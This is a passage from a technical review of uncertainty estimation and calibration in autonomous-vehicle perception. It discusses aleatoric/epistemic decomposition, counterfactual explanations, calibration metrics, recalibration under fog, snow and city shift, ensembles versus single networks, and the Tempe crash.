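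McAllister and colleagues want a passenger to be able to ask why the car suddenly shifted left and hear that it was giving a cyclist on the right more space. This answer refers to something in the scene and includes no uncertainty estimate. "Why" questions usually involve a contrast, such as why the model chose "bicycle" rather than "pedestrian". A good answer identifies something, such as the wheels, that would have changed the output if it had been different. A score of 0.67 for "bicycle" only restates the output more precisely. One network might reach 0.67 because of the wheels, and another because nearly every figure on similar roads in its training data was a cyclist. The score would be the same, but an engineer would want to fix the second network.

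Supporters can reply that the estimate does not have to explain the label. It could explain the doubt about the label, which is often what a person needs to know. Spelled out, this argument has three premises:

1. The estimate rises when there is a reason to doubt the output.
2. Its aleatoric and epistemic parts identify that reason.
3. The person or component that receives the estimate can act on the reason.

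If only the first premise holds, an uncertainty estimate is a warning that could have many different causes. The second premise would make it an explanation. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* that knowing a model is uncertain about a medical image is not enough, because people also need to know whether the image is ambiguous or the model has seen too few similar ones.

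### Does the estimate rise when there is a reason for doubt?

An uncertainty estimate often explains a decision. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. Total uncertainty rose for both a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation. Falconmore used Bayesian networks to steer a car in the Carla driving simulator, and epistemic uncertainty spiked as the car approached an obstacle.

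However, the size of an uncertainty estimate means little unless an assessor knows which method produced it. On the same polygons, the Laplace approximation gave about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble. The assessor therefore cannot tell whether 0.4 bits is high or low without a record of the values that the model being assessed produces on ordinary images.

A more serious problem is that some reasons for doubt leave no trace in the estimate. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, give a formula that shows why. They start from all the functions that could have produced the training data, weighted by how plausible each one is, and ask how large a model's error would be on average if one of them were the truth. For squared errors, the result is

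expected error = noise + spread of the plausible answers + (model's answer − centre of the plausible answers)²

The noise is aleatoric, and the other two terms together are epistemic. Suppose the plausible distances to a pedestrian have a mean of 20 metres and a variance of 1, and measurement noise has a variance of 4. Five networks with a shared bias all estimate about 24 metres. The expected squared error is 4 + 1 + 16 = 21, of which 17 is epistemic. The variance of the networks' answers is only 0.5, because it does not include the bias. When Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods, every method's epistemic estimates followed the spread more closely than they followed the full epistemic error.

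The first premise therefore holds better for high estimates than for low ones. A high estimate usually has some cause, but a low one may mean either that the output is reliable or that every network has made the same mistake.

### Do the two parts identify the reason?

The usual split measures aleatoric uncertainty by the networks' average entropy and epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues examined these measures in cases where the answer is known in advance. They considered a model's belief about a probability, such as the true chance that figures like this one are pedestrians. The table shows four such beliefs. The last column gives each belief's variance, an alternative measure of epistemic uncertainty.

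| Belief about the probability | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| Either exactly 0 or exactly 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| Anything from 0.6 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.013 |

The first row is the standard way to represent complete ignorance, so all of its uncertainty should be epistemic, yet the formula attributes 72% of it to the data. The second belief reflects much more information, since it rules out everything except certainty in one outcome or the other, but its epistemic uncertainty is the highest possible. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. The beliefs in the last two rows are equally wide, and so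 equally informed, but their epistemic parts differ.

They also doubt that the two parts can be added to give the total. A model that has seen no data should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum epistemic uncertainty. If the two maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric part of zero, even for a very noisy task. Any estimate of the noise relies on what the model has learned so far, so gaps in that knowledge distort the estimate.

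*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms (2026)* uses variance in place of entropy and states that this split avoids the faults. The table only partly supports this. Variance is the same in the last two rows, as it should be, but it is three times as high for the second belief as for complete ignorance, so the first fault remains.

Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks, and Laplace approximations with ten samples, on small photographs and handwritten digits. They increased the training set from 1% of the images to all of them. The noise in the images was the same throughout, so the aleatoric part should have approached a constant level from below. In three of the four cases, it instead started high and fell as the training set grew. When they shrank the images, some to only three pixels wide, accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric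 part rose, as expected. But the epistemic part mostly stayed very low.

Their rectangle experiment bears most directly on the second premise. The rectangles became ambiguous as they came closer to squares, so the aleatoric part should have risen. It did with the ensemble, but with the Laplace approximation nearly all of the increase was epistemic. The polygons were unfamiliar, so the epistemic part should have risen. It did with the Laplace approximation, but with the ensemble both parts rose. An engineer who read the parts as reasons would have drawn different conclusions about the same image depending on the method.

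Something similar happens with road data. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation (2024)* compares two maps of epistemic uncertainty for the same lidar scan. Both show low uncertainty on the street, but only one does on the terrain beside it, even though the training data contained plenty of terrain.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, measured how far the two parts differ in practice. They computed both parts for every test image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using twelve methods, including dropout, deep ensembles and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, where 1 means that both parts put the images in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. On the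 tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. With correlations this high, reporting both parts gives little more information than reporting one.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rare in ImageNet, so the networks have had less practice with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. This result does little to support the premise, because the distance measure was tuned on images with a certain level of blur and other damage, and its advantage at spotting damaged images disappeared at the next level up.

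Aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also each serve the purpose meant for the other. *Position (2025)*, a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, cites work in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones did.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen et al., 2025) argues that the problem starts with the concepts themselves. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the networks and the uncertainty that would remain after infinite training. These are different quantities, and the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover them all. The paper also argues that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty more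 data would remove, and can do so poorly.

For example, a model with no data about a coin has the belief in the first row of the table, with an epistemic part of 0.28 bits. Enough tosses will remove the entire bit of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 is an average over all the coins that are possible under this belief, so it doesn't show how much uncertainty tossing this particular coin will remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested simple models for which they could calculate everything exactly, and found that the estimate was inaccurate after a few observations but improved with more data. This is a problem for explanation, because people mostly ask for reasons about unusual inputs, for which the model has few observations.

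They add that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the developer plans to collect. Another million images of empty motorways would not help a detector recognise people with bicycles. A complete statement of the reason would have to identify the data that would remove the doubt, which a single number cannot do.

Some of the newer evidence is mixed. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated in models that assign a class to every pixel, using toy shapes, lung scans and street scenes. For the street scenes, they trained on images from the video game GTA V and tested on photographs from German and other cities. They created ambiguity by randomly swapping some labels, such as "person", a third of the time. They could separate the two kinds of uncertainty in the toy images, but not reliably in real ones. Christensen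 and colleagues object that random swapping imitates ambiguity poorly, because a few hand-written lines of code could reproduce it perfectly.

Christensen and colleagues trained and tested 19 combinations of methods on lung, throat and eye scans, each marked by four or five specialists. They checked whether, as expected, the epistemic part was better at spotting altered images and the aleatoric part was better at predicting where the specialists disagreed. This held for most combinations and tasks, and ensembles did best. For methods other than ensembles, however, success at spotting altered images also depended on how the model handled ambiguity, which should not have mattered. They warn that their score does not directly measure how strongly the two parts depend on each other.

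The most favourable result comes from Wizgall, Mucsányi and colleagues. They took 13 real tabular datasets and generated the target values from known formulas with known noise, so that they could calculate the true uncertainties. When epistemic uncertainty meant the spread of plausible answers, its true values had a correlation of 0.42 with the true aleatoric values. The correlation between the two estimates was close to this, at 0.36 for deep ensembles and 0.50 for dropout. The researchers conclude that the mixing is less severe than the 2024 study suggested. However, if epistemic uncertainty also includes the model's bias, most methods mix the two too much. Methods with little mixing were not always accurate. Across all methods, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

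These results contradict those of Mucsányi and colleagues less than they seem to, because the task was to predict numbers from tables rather than to classify images. A network that predicts a number can have a separate output for the variance, whereas a classifier derives both parts of the uncertainty from the same set of scores. Splitting the uncertainty may therefore be more meaningful for the position of a pedestrian's box than for the label "pedestrian", but nobody has shown this for a detector whose true uncertainties are known.

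Researchers can also design a model to keep epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separate. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition (2026)* uses a model that first predicts concepts people understand, then predicts the label from them. For a street scene, these concepts might be "has wheels" or "is upright". The epistemic estimate correlated with the model's errors. The aleatoric estimate correlated with disagreement among annotators, but only on datasets where several people had labelled each example. Many driving datasets have a single label per object, so this approach would require much more annotation.

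Researchers do not agree on which test should decide the matter. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty (2026)* compared fourteen methods on several common tests with the same set-up, and methods that did well on one test did badly on another. On present evidence, the two parts can be informative as averages over many inputs, especially with ensembles, but they are not reliable enough to explain doubt about one figure in one frame.

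### Asking what makes the model unsure

Another approach is to treat the uncertainty itself as the output that needs explaining. Bhatt and colleagues point to CLUE, a method that Antorán and colleagues published in 2021. It produces a counterfactual, an altered version of the input that would have led to a different result. Here, the different result is a confident prediction. The method works as follows:

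1. Train a generative model on the training images. One half of it, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and the other half, the decoder, turns such a list back into an image.
2. Encode the uncertain image x₀ to get a starting list.
3. Decode the list, run the resulting image through the classifier and calculate the entropy of its scores.
4. Change the list in small steps so as to minimise the entropy plus a penalty for moving away from the original: H(decoded image) + d(decoded image, x₀).
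5. When the total stops falling, decode the final list and compare the image with x₀. The differences indicate what made the classifier unsure.

The penalty keeps the changes small. Suppose the original entropy is 1 bit. Removing the bicycle's front wheel lowers it to 0.2 with a distance penalty of 0.3, for a total of 0.5. Replacing the whole figure with a clear view of a pedestrian lowers it to 0.1 with a penalty of 0.9, for a total of 1.0. The method would select the first change, and the engineer would learn that the wheel was the source of the uncertainty. This comes much closer to answering "why" than the entropy value alone.

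The method uses a generative model because a direct search over pixels would tend to find patterns of faint noise that make a classifier confident but mean nothing to a person. The generative model also limits which counterfactuals the method can produce. If the training images contain hardly anyone walking beside a bicycle, the decoder may be unable to draw such a person and may turn her into a cyclist. Part of the difference between the images would then come from the decoder rather than from the classifier's uncertainty. A confident counterfactual can also be wrong, since the method searches for low entropy and not for the correct label. Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on handwritten digits and tabular data, which are far simpler than a street at night.

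Attribution methods divide the uncertainty among the pixels of the original image, without the generative model. One way is to cover patches of the image, as for saliency maps, but record the entropy instead of the score for "pedestrian". If covering the wheels lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.4, the wheels account for 0.6 bits of it. If covering the legs raises the entropy, the legs were reducing the model's uncertainty. McAllister and colleagues proposed this kind of analysis in 2017 and suggested also tracing how each change affects the car's later components.

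A map that attributes uncertainty to pixels is faithful if it reflects what the model uses. A common test greys out the pixels with the highest attributed uncertainty and checks whether the model's uncertainty falls faster than it does after greying out random pixels. But grey patches make the image unfamiliar, so the test can add uncertainty while removing its original source. This is a bigger problem for uncertainty maps than for ordinary saliency maps. If the uncertainty stays the same, either the map was wrong or the two effects cancelled out. Repeating the test with blurred or redrawn patches helps somewhat, but the result then depends on how the patches were filled.

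An attribution map also has the problems of the uncertainty estimate it divides up. If two methods give different values for the epistemic share of the uncertainty, as they did for the rectangles, their maps of epistemic uncertainty will explain different quantities.

Falconmore instead measures how uncertain an explanation is. A Bayesian neural network has many plausible sets of weights, and each may rely on different pixels. Her method samples several networks, makes an explanation for each, merges these into one "covering explanation" and calculates the probability that it also holds for a randomly chosen network. If the wheels and legs explain the label for eight networks out of ten, the probability is about 0.8. She applied this to handwritten digits and German traffic signs with three standard attribution methods. The method provides an explanation and its probability together, but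 as two separate pieces of information. The detector of Beemelmanns and colleagues similarly displays attention maps next to its uncertainties. Fresz and colleagues mention that some authors call for an uncertainty estimate with every explanation, so that users know when to distrust it.

### Can the recipient act on the reason?

The reason for the doubt makes no difference to a planner deciding whether to brake now. The expected loss from each action depends only on the average score, which is the same whether five networks all output 0.5 or their scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 and average 0.5. The reason matters over the next few seconds, because doubt caused by distance shrinks as the car gets closer, while doubt caused by missing training data may not. McAllister and colleagues note that a planner can move the car to get a better view. If it did so because the estimate was wrongly labelled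 aleatoric, the car would approach something the model will never recognise. Given how unreliable the labels are, a cautious design would slow the car whichever label the estimate has.

The warning must also come early enough. In Falconmore's simulations, the best network's warnings began about 20 metres before a collision. That is enough for a car braking hard on a dry road to stop from 30 mph, which takes about 13 metres, but not from 45 mph, which takes about 29. A human driver needs extra time to react and, whatever the reason for the warning, can do little except take over.

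Engineers benefit more because they have time. They can use epistemic uncertainty to choose which new images to label, which is called active learning. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information was a better guide than total entropy, even though it was usually a worse estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove. They suggest that it works because it approximates how much information the next example will provide about the model's weights. An estimate can therefore guide action even if its usual interpretation is wrong, so success in active learning doesn't prove that the estimate explains anything.

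An assessor cannot act on "0.35 bits of epistemic uncertainty" because no requirement for the detector mentions it. The estimate becomes useful when it leads to a prediction that can be tested. If the developer claims that the uncertainty comes from a lack of training images of people with bicycles, the assessor can ask for a new version trained with a few thousand more and check whether the uncertainty decreases on a separate test set. If it does, the experiment supports the developer's explanation, which the estimate had only suggested.

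### What an estimate could have explained at Tempe

The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash includes the changing labels but not the scores, so any uncertainty estimate here is hypothetical. If the scores had been spread evenly over "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", the entropy would have been 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options. That estimate would have been well founded, and the first premise would have held for the label.

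The estimate could also have been useful. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second. When the label stopped alternating between "vehicle" and "other", 2.7 seconds before impact, the car would have been about 54 metres away, almost twice the distance it needed to stop. A planner that slowed down for any object with an unstable label could have prevented the collision. If Uber's car had used such a planner, the estimate would have been part of the explanation for its braking.

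The estimate would have been less helpful in explaining why the system was uncertain. The changing labels came mostly from lidar, which supplies its own light, so darkness is a less likely aleatoric cause than it first appears. A shortage of training examples, an epistemic cause, is possible. The designers had also made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, a possible cause that fits neither category. Every network trained within that design would have shared the assumption, so comparing networks would not have revealed it. CLUE or an attribution map might have shown that the bicycle or the bags on it caused the confusion, giving the engineers something to look for in their data.

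The most important failure was in predicting the pedestrian's path. Radar and lidar had registered an object for more than five seconds, and the car did not need to know what it was to avoid it. But each time the software changed the object's label, it erased the object's tracking history, so it kept mispredicting the path. An uncertainty estimate for the label would have shown that the label was unstable, but not that changing it erased the evidence of movement. An engineer had to read how the tracker worked to learn that.

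At times, neither the software nor the operator was in a position to respond. According to the NTSB, the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber had designed to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator was looking at a phone. Even a perfectly calibrated uncertainty estimate could not have explained why Uber had accepted that delay, or why its safety risk assessment had missed people who cross in the middle of a block.

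## Does reported uncertainty match the real error rate?

Designers who make a planner brake for a box with a "pedestrian" score of 0.05 expect about 5% of such boxes to contain pedestrians. If the true share is 1%, the car brakes unnecessarily far more often than they intended, and if it is 30%, the planner's calculations of expected loss understate the danger. Engineers check this by comparing the detector's scores with labelled data. The comparison covers only boxes that the detector reports, normally for object types it was trained on, so missed and unfamiliar objects need separate evidence.

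### Three ways to measure the match

For confidence scores, the usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). Engineers sort the boxes into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the precision, which is the share of boxes that match a real object:

D-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |s_b − π_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, n is the total number of boxes, s_b is the bin's average confidence and π_b is its precision. Suppose one bin has 600 boxes with an average confidence of 0.9, and 80% of them are right. The only other bin has 400 boxes with an average confidence of 0.5, and 45% of them are right. The D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

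Whether reported uncertainty matches the real error rate depends on what counts as a correct detection. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) counts a box as correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the centre of a real object. The paper also reports a stricter version of the error, in which a matched box counts as 1 − d/2, where d is the distance in metres, so a box that is half a metre off counts as 0.75. For the paper's camera-based detector, the D-ECE was 8.6% but the stricter error was 27.2%, and none of the corrections tested brought the stricter error below 22%. A score of 0.8 may therefore be a fair estimate of the chance that a pedestrian is somewhere near the box, but a poor guide to how close the pedestrian is to it.

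Box coordinates need a different measure because their uncertainty is a standard deviation rather than a probability. A predicted position and its standard deviation define an interval for any chosen probability p, and the 50% interval should contain the true position for half of all objects. The miscalibration area (MCA) adds up the deviations over all values of p:

MCA = ∫₀¹ |π̂(p) − p| dp

where π̂(p) is the share of objects whose true position falls inside the interval for p. The worst possible value is 50%. If errors follow a bell curve and every standard deviation is half as large as it should be, the MCA is about 20%. The calculation leaves out boxes that match no real object. It also treats intervals that are too wide and too narrow alike, although a car passing a cyclist is in much more danger from the narrow ones.

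Neither measure tests whether uncertainty separates wrong boxes from right ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong boxes have uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.3, and three right boxes have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong box has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

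Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, use a measure closer to how a car would act on an uncertainty estimate. They treat every output above a chosen uncertainty threshold as uncertain and the rest as certain. The "remaining error rate" is the share of all outputs that are certain but wrong. They report it with the "remaining accuracy rate", the share that are certain and right, because a model that treats everything as uncertain makes no confident errors but leaves the car permanently in its fallback mode. With a threshold of 0.35, the five boxes above give a remaining error rate of 20% and a remaining accuracy rate of 40%.

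### Correcting the scores after training

Engineers can often reduce calibration error without retraining the network. They set aside some labelled images as a calibration set and fit a simple formula that converts the network's scores into better ones. Temperature scaling uses a single constant T:

p = sigmoid(z / T)

where z is the raw score and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 2 normally becomes 0.88. With T = 2 it becomes 0.73. Engineers choose the T that makes the true labels in the calibration set most probable.

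Temperature scaling moves all scores towards 0.5 or all away from it. It cannot lower both 0.9 and 0.42, which a detector may need if it is overconfident throughout. Platt scaling adds a second constant:

p = sigmoid(az + b)

With a = 1 and b = −0.7, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.42 becomes 0.26. The best box for the night-time pedestrian, which scored 0.42, therefore no longer passes the threshold of 0.3, so engineers who recalibrate a detector also have to reset its threshold. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any step function that never decreases.

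Temperature and Platt scaling do not change the order of the scores, as long as the same formula applies to every box and its slope a is positive. They can therefore bring the D-ECE close to zero without changing the AUROC. A detector recalibrated this way gives better probabilities, but its scores separate correct boxes from wrong ones no better than before.

For box coordinates, engineers divide each predicted standard deviation by a constant and choose the constant that gives the smallest MCA.

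### The RWTH Aachen detector and test car

Beemelmanns and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University applied these corrections to their detector with a variance head. The detector is a transformer, a network that weighs all parts of its input against each other, and it combines lidar with six cameras. They trained it on nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. They calibrated it on 30% of the validation set, tested it on the other 70%, and discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.3. The table gives their results in per cent.

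| Correction | Detections (D-ECE) | Position (MCA) | Orientation (MCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.6 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Platt scaling | 1.0 | not applicable | not applicable |

A correction with only two constants reduced the average gap between confidence and precision from about 11.6 percentage points to about 1.0. Detection accuracy stayed the same.

Orientation barely improved, so something other than scale must be wrong. If its errors followed a bell curve and the standard deviations were all off by the same factor, an MCA of 6.7% would correspond to a factor of about 1.24, and dividing by a constant would have removed almost all of the calibration error. A plausible cause is that detectors sometimes mistake the front of an object for its rear, which makes most heading errors small and a few close to 180 degrees. Differences between object types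 also matter. For the lidar detector in *Query2Uncertainty*, a single constant reduced the calibration error for orientation from 14.6% to 7.5%, and a separate constant for each class reduced it to 6.0%.

Beemelmanns and colleagues report no measure of ranking, so their results do not show whether the wrong boxes had higher uncertainty. They did test their attention maps, which show where the transformer drew its information. Detection performance fell much faster when they masked the regions with the most attention than when they masked random regions (the area under the performance curve was 12, versus 52 for random masking). This is some evidence that the maps reflect what the detector uses. The study also offers separate evidence that the detector's confidence scores match its precision.

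The lidar-only version in the team's research car, karl, uses two front-facing lidars, and the team retrained and recalibrated it on their own recordings. A dashboard screen shows the detected boxes with their uncertainties, an overall uncertainty state on a scale from "uncertain" to "certain", and the attention map laid over the three-dimensional scene. It also shows a model card and a data card, which briefly describe the model's intended use, known limits and training data. The paper gives calibration figures only for nuScenes, so the detector in the table has different sensors and training data from the one whose output passengers see in the car.

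To make the detector more robust, the team randomly hid all the cameras or all the lidar during training. They tested it on MultiCorrupt, a version of nuScenes with ten kinds of artificial damage, including fog, snow and darkness, at three levels of severity. With this training, the detector scored on average 7.2% higher than a reference detector, compared with 0.9% higher without it. In snow, the advantage grew from 1.5% to 9.9%. These figures measure accuracy; the team did not report calibration on the damaged data. A detector that still finds most cars in snow may be far too confident about the boxes it gets wrong.

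### Fog, night, snow and a new city

Recalibration relies on the car meeting the same conditions as those in the calibration set. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when conditions differ. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and fog, at five intensities. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortion, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit.

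*Query2Uncertainty* applies this test to two road detectors, one using six cameras and the other using lidar. The team, which includes two of the researchers behind the Aachen test car, calibrated both detectors on undamaged data and tested them on MultiCorrupt. They also proposed a correction that responds to unfamiliar input. These detectors represent each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. The team fitted a density model to the lists for correctly detected training objects, so a low density means that a candidate is unlike any of them. They then combined the density with the confidence before applying isotonic regression. The table shows the D-ECE in per cent, with a separate correction for each class.

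| Condition | Camera, isotonic | Camera, isotonic with density | Lidar, isotonic | Lidar, isotonic with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Excess brightness | 9.1 | 8.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Average of all damage | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

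With ordinary isotonic regression, fog doubled the camera detector's error and darkness nearly tripled it, while snow nearly quadrupled the lidar detector's error. Recalibration was still worthwhile, because uncorrected errors under damage averaged 13.0% for cameras and 22.5% for lidar. For the camera detector, only corrections fitted once for all classes were little better than no correction under damage, leaving errors of about 12%, though the paper describes ordinary corrections in general this way.

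The density correction helps less than its average suggests. It made calibration worse in fog for both sensors and in snow for lidar. Its advantage for cameras comes from the darkness condition. Excluding darkness, the camera average would be 7.4% with the correction and 7.2% without it. On the stricter measure that includes distance, the correction improved the camera detector under every kind of damage, so it seems to capture something about how accurately a box is positioned.

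Moving to a new city affected the two kinds of uncertainty very differently. The team trained and calibrated the camera detector on drives in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The D-ECE was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with density added, so the density correction helped more here than in bad weather. For position, temperature scaling left an MCA of 8.6%, compared with 1.7% on the ordinary test set and 3.8% under artificial damage. Adding density only reduced the Singapore MCA to 8.4%. The fivefold increase over the ordinary test set is evidence against the paper's description of geometric features as fairly stable between places. Part of the increase may come from the smaller training set, which excluded the Singapore drives.

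An assessor could conclude from these numbers that a D-ECE of 3% in a developer's report supports the confidence scores only for conditions like those of the test. If the operational design domain includes fog or a second city, D-ECE needs to be measured there too. The figures for artificial weather are only a rough substitute for measurements in real weather, because darkening a daytime recording, for example, does not add headlights, reflections or people in dark coats.

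In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) tested a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on photographs taken in real darkness, rain and snow. They trained it only on daytime or clear-weather images and ran it five times per image with Monte Carlo dropout. They calculated the rank correlation between each image's average uncertainty and its actual error. The correlation was 0.68 by day and 0.77 at night. For the network trained on clear weather, it was 0.74 in clear conditions, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. The uncertainty estimate thus ranked whole images by error about as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones.

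This result is encouraging for a runtime monitor that decides when a car should slow down, but it is weaker evidence about single objects. A distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that mislabelling all of them hardly changes the image's average error. A rank correlation would also be the same if every uncertainty estimate were ten times too small, so it cannot show whether a method underestimates or overestimates errors, although Vogt and colleagues infer from correlations below 1 that theirs tends to underestimate them.

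In *OCCUQ*, Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) studied a third task, occupancy prediction. Their network uses six cameras to divide the space around the car into 640,000 cubes, each half a metre wide, and predicts what each cube contains. They calculated calibration error as in D-ECE, but with cubes instead of boxes. On images degraded by artificial fog, snow and other effects, the error was 6.5% without correction and 3.5% with temperature scaling. When they let the temperature vary with the density of the network's features, the error fell to 1.7%.

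These errors can't be compared directly with the detectors' much larger ones because the tasks are too different. Most of the cubes around a car contain only air, which is easy to predict. If the average covers all of them, the average error can be low even when the network is badly calibrated for the few cubes that contain a cyclist.

### Ensembles, dropout and single-pass methods

Heidrich and colleagues also compared their method with the two standard methods. The density method needs only one pass through one network. The AUROC in this table measures how well uncertainty separates damaged scenes from undamaged ones, not wrong outputs from right ones.

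| Method | Calibration error under damage | AUROC for damaged scenes | Seconds per frame | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, fixed temperature | 3.5% | 0.54 | 0.42 | 7.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 5 passes | not reported | 0.63 | 2.11 | 7.1 |
| Ensemble of 5, variable temperature | 1.7% | 0.70 | 2.11 | 35.5 |
| Density, variable temperature | 1.7% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 7.1 |

The density method matched the ensemble's calibration on damaged data and took about a fifth of the time. On undamaged data the ensemble was slightly better, with an error of 1.5% against 2.0%. None of the methods could reliably locate a fault. When the team damaged only the front camera and looked for the affected region, the density method's AUROC was 0.58 and the ensemble's was 0.55, both barely better than guessing.

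Ensembles did much worse on boxes. *Query2Uncertainty* reports a D-ECE of 9.1% for an ensemble of six camera detectors and 9.5% for six dropout passes, compared with 8.6% for a single uncorrected detector. The ensemble also found objects less accurately than a single detector. For position, the MCA was 28.9% for the ensemble, 35.9% for dropout, and 4.4% for a variance head using a single pass.

The ensembles' poor results for boxes in this comparison seem to reflect the way the boxes were merged more than any general weakness of ensembles. The team had to group boxes from different networks before averaging them, and in nuScenes, where traffic cones and barriers stand close together, the grouping often merged neighbouring objects. They also took the position uncertainty only from the spread between boxes, without the variance heads that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use in their ensembles,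 and compared ensembles that had not been recalibrated with single networks that had. Occupancy prediction avoids the grouping problem because every network makes predictions for the same set of cubes. There, the uncorrected ensemble had a calibration error of 3.9% on undamaged data, against 5.8% for the single network.

Ensembles generally beat dropout where grouping is unnecessary. Henne and colleagues compared several methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs, and ensembles gave the best balance of remaining error and remaining accuracy on all three. Five networks were enough for good results, whereas dropout needed 10 to 20 passes and still improved slightly with 100.

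Vogt and colleagues reduced the computation dropout needs by running each video frame once with dropout on and comparing the outputs of successive frames, instead of running each image several times. The same pass can supply the car's normal output, since a dropout rate of 0.2 did not measurably increase the error. The drawback, as with the method of Sudhakar and colleagues, is that motion between frames counts as uncertainty. Comparing nine frames instead of three nearly doubled the average uncertainty, from 0.033 to 0.065, and lower frame rates raised it further. Driving faster down the same street would therefore raise the estimate, even if the network were equally accurate.

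### Could one larger network replace an ensemble?

Comparing an ensemble with one of its members is unfair because the ensemble's extra computation could be used for one larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that a suitable larger network offers the same benefits as an ensemble, including better uncertainty estimates.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. If a model gives 0.67 to "bicycle", 0.24 to "pedestrian" and 0.09 to "car" and the object is a bicycle, the score is 0.33² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 0.17. An ensemble of four small networks and one network four times as wide both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer, harder set of similar photographs. They also tended to improve on a single small network for the same images,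 with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

In a further experiment, Abe and colleagues tested the usual reason for trusting ensembles, that their members should disagree more about unfamiliar images. The members did disagree more, but each was also less certain on its own. When the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member uncertainty, the disagreement was almost identical, so it added almost no sign of unfamiliarity beyond the members' own scores. They warn against using disagreement to tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which agrees with the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between the two.

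The argument has a gap because Abe and colleagues matched the networks by performance, not computation. A layer four times as wide has about sixteen times as many weights, because both its inputs and its outputs grow, whereas four copies of a network have only four times as many. In their main example, the ensemble therefore needed less computation to reach the same score. They acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and that the choice may depend on the available budget. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier tried doubling the number of filters in each layer, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong distortion.

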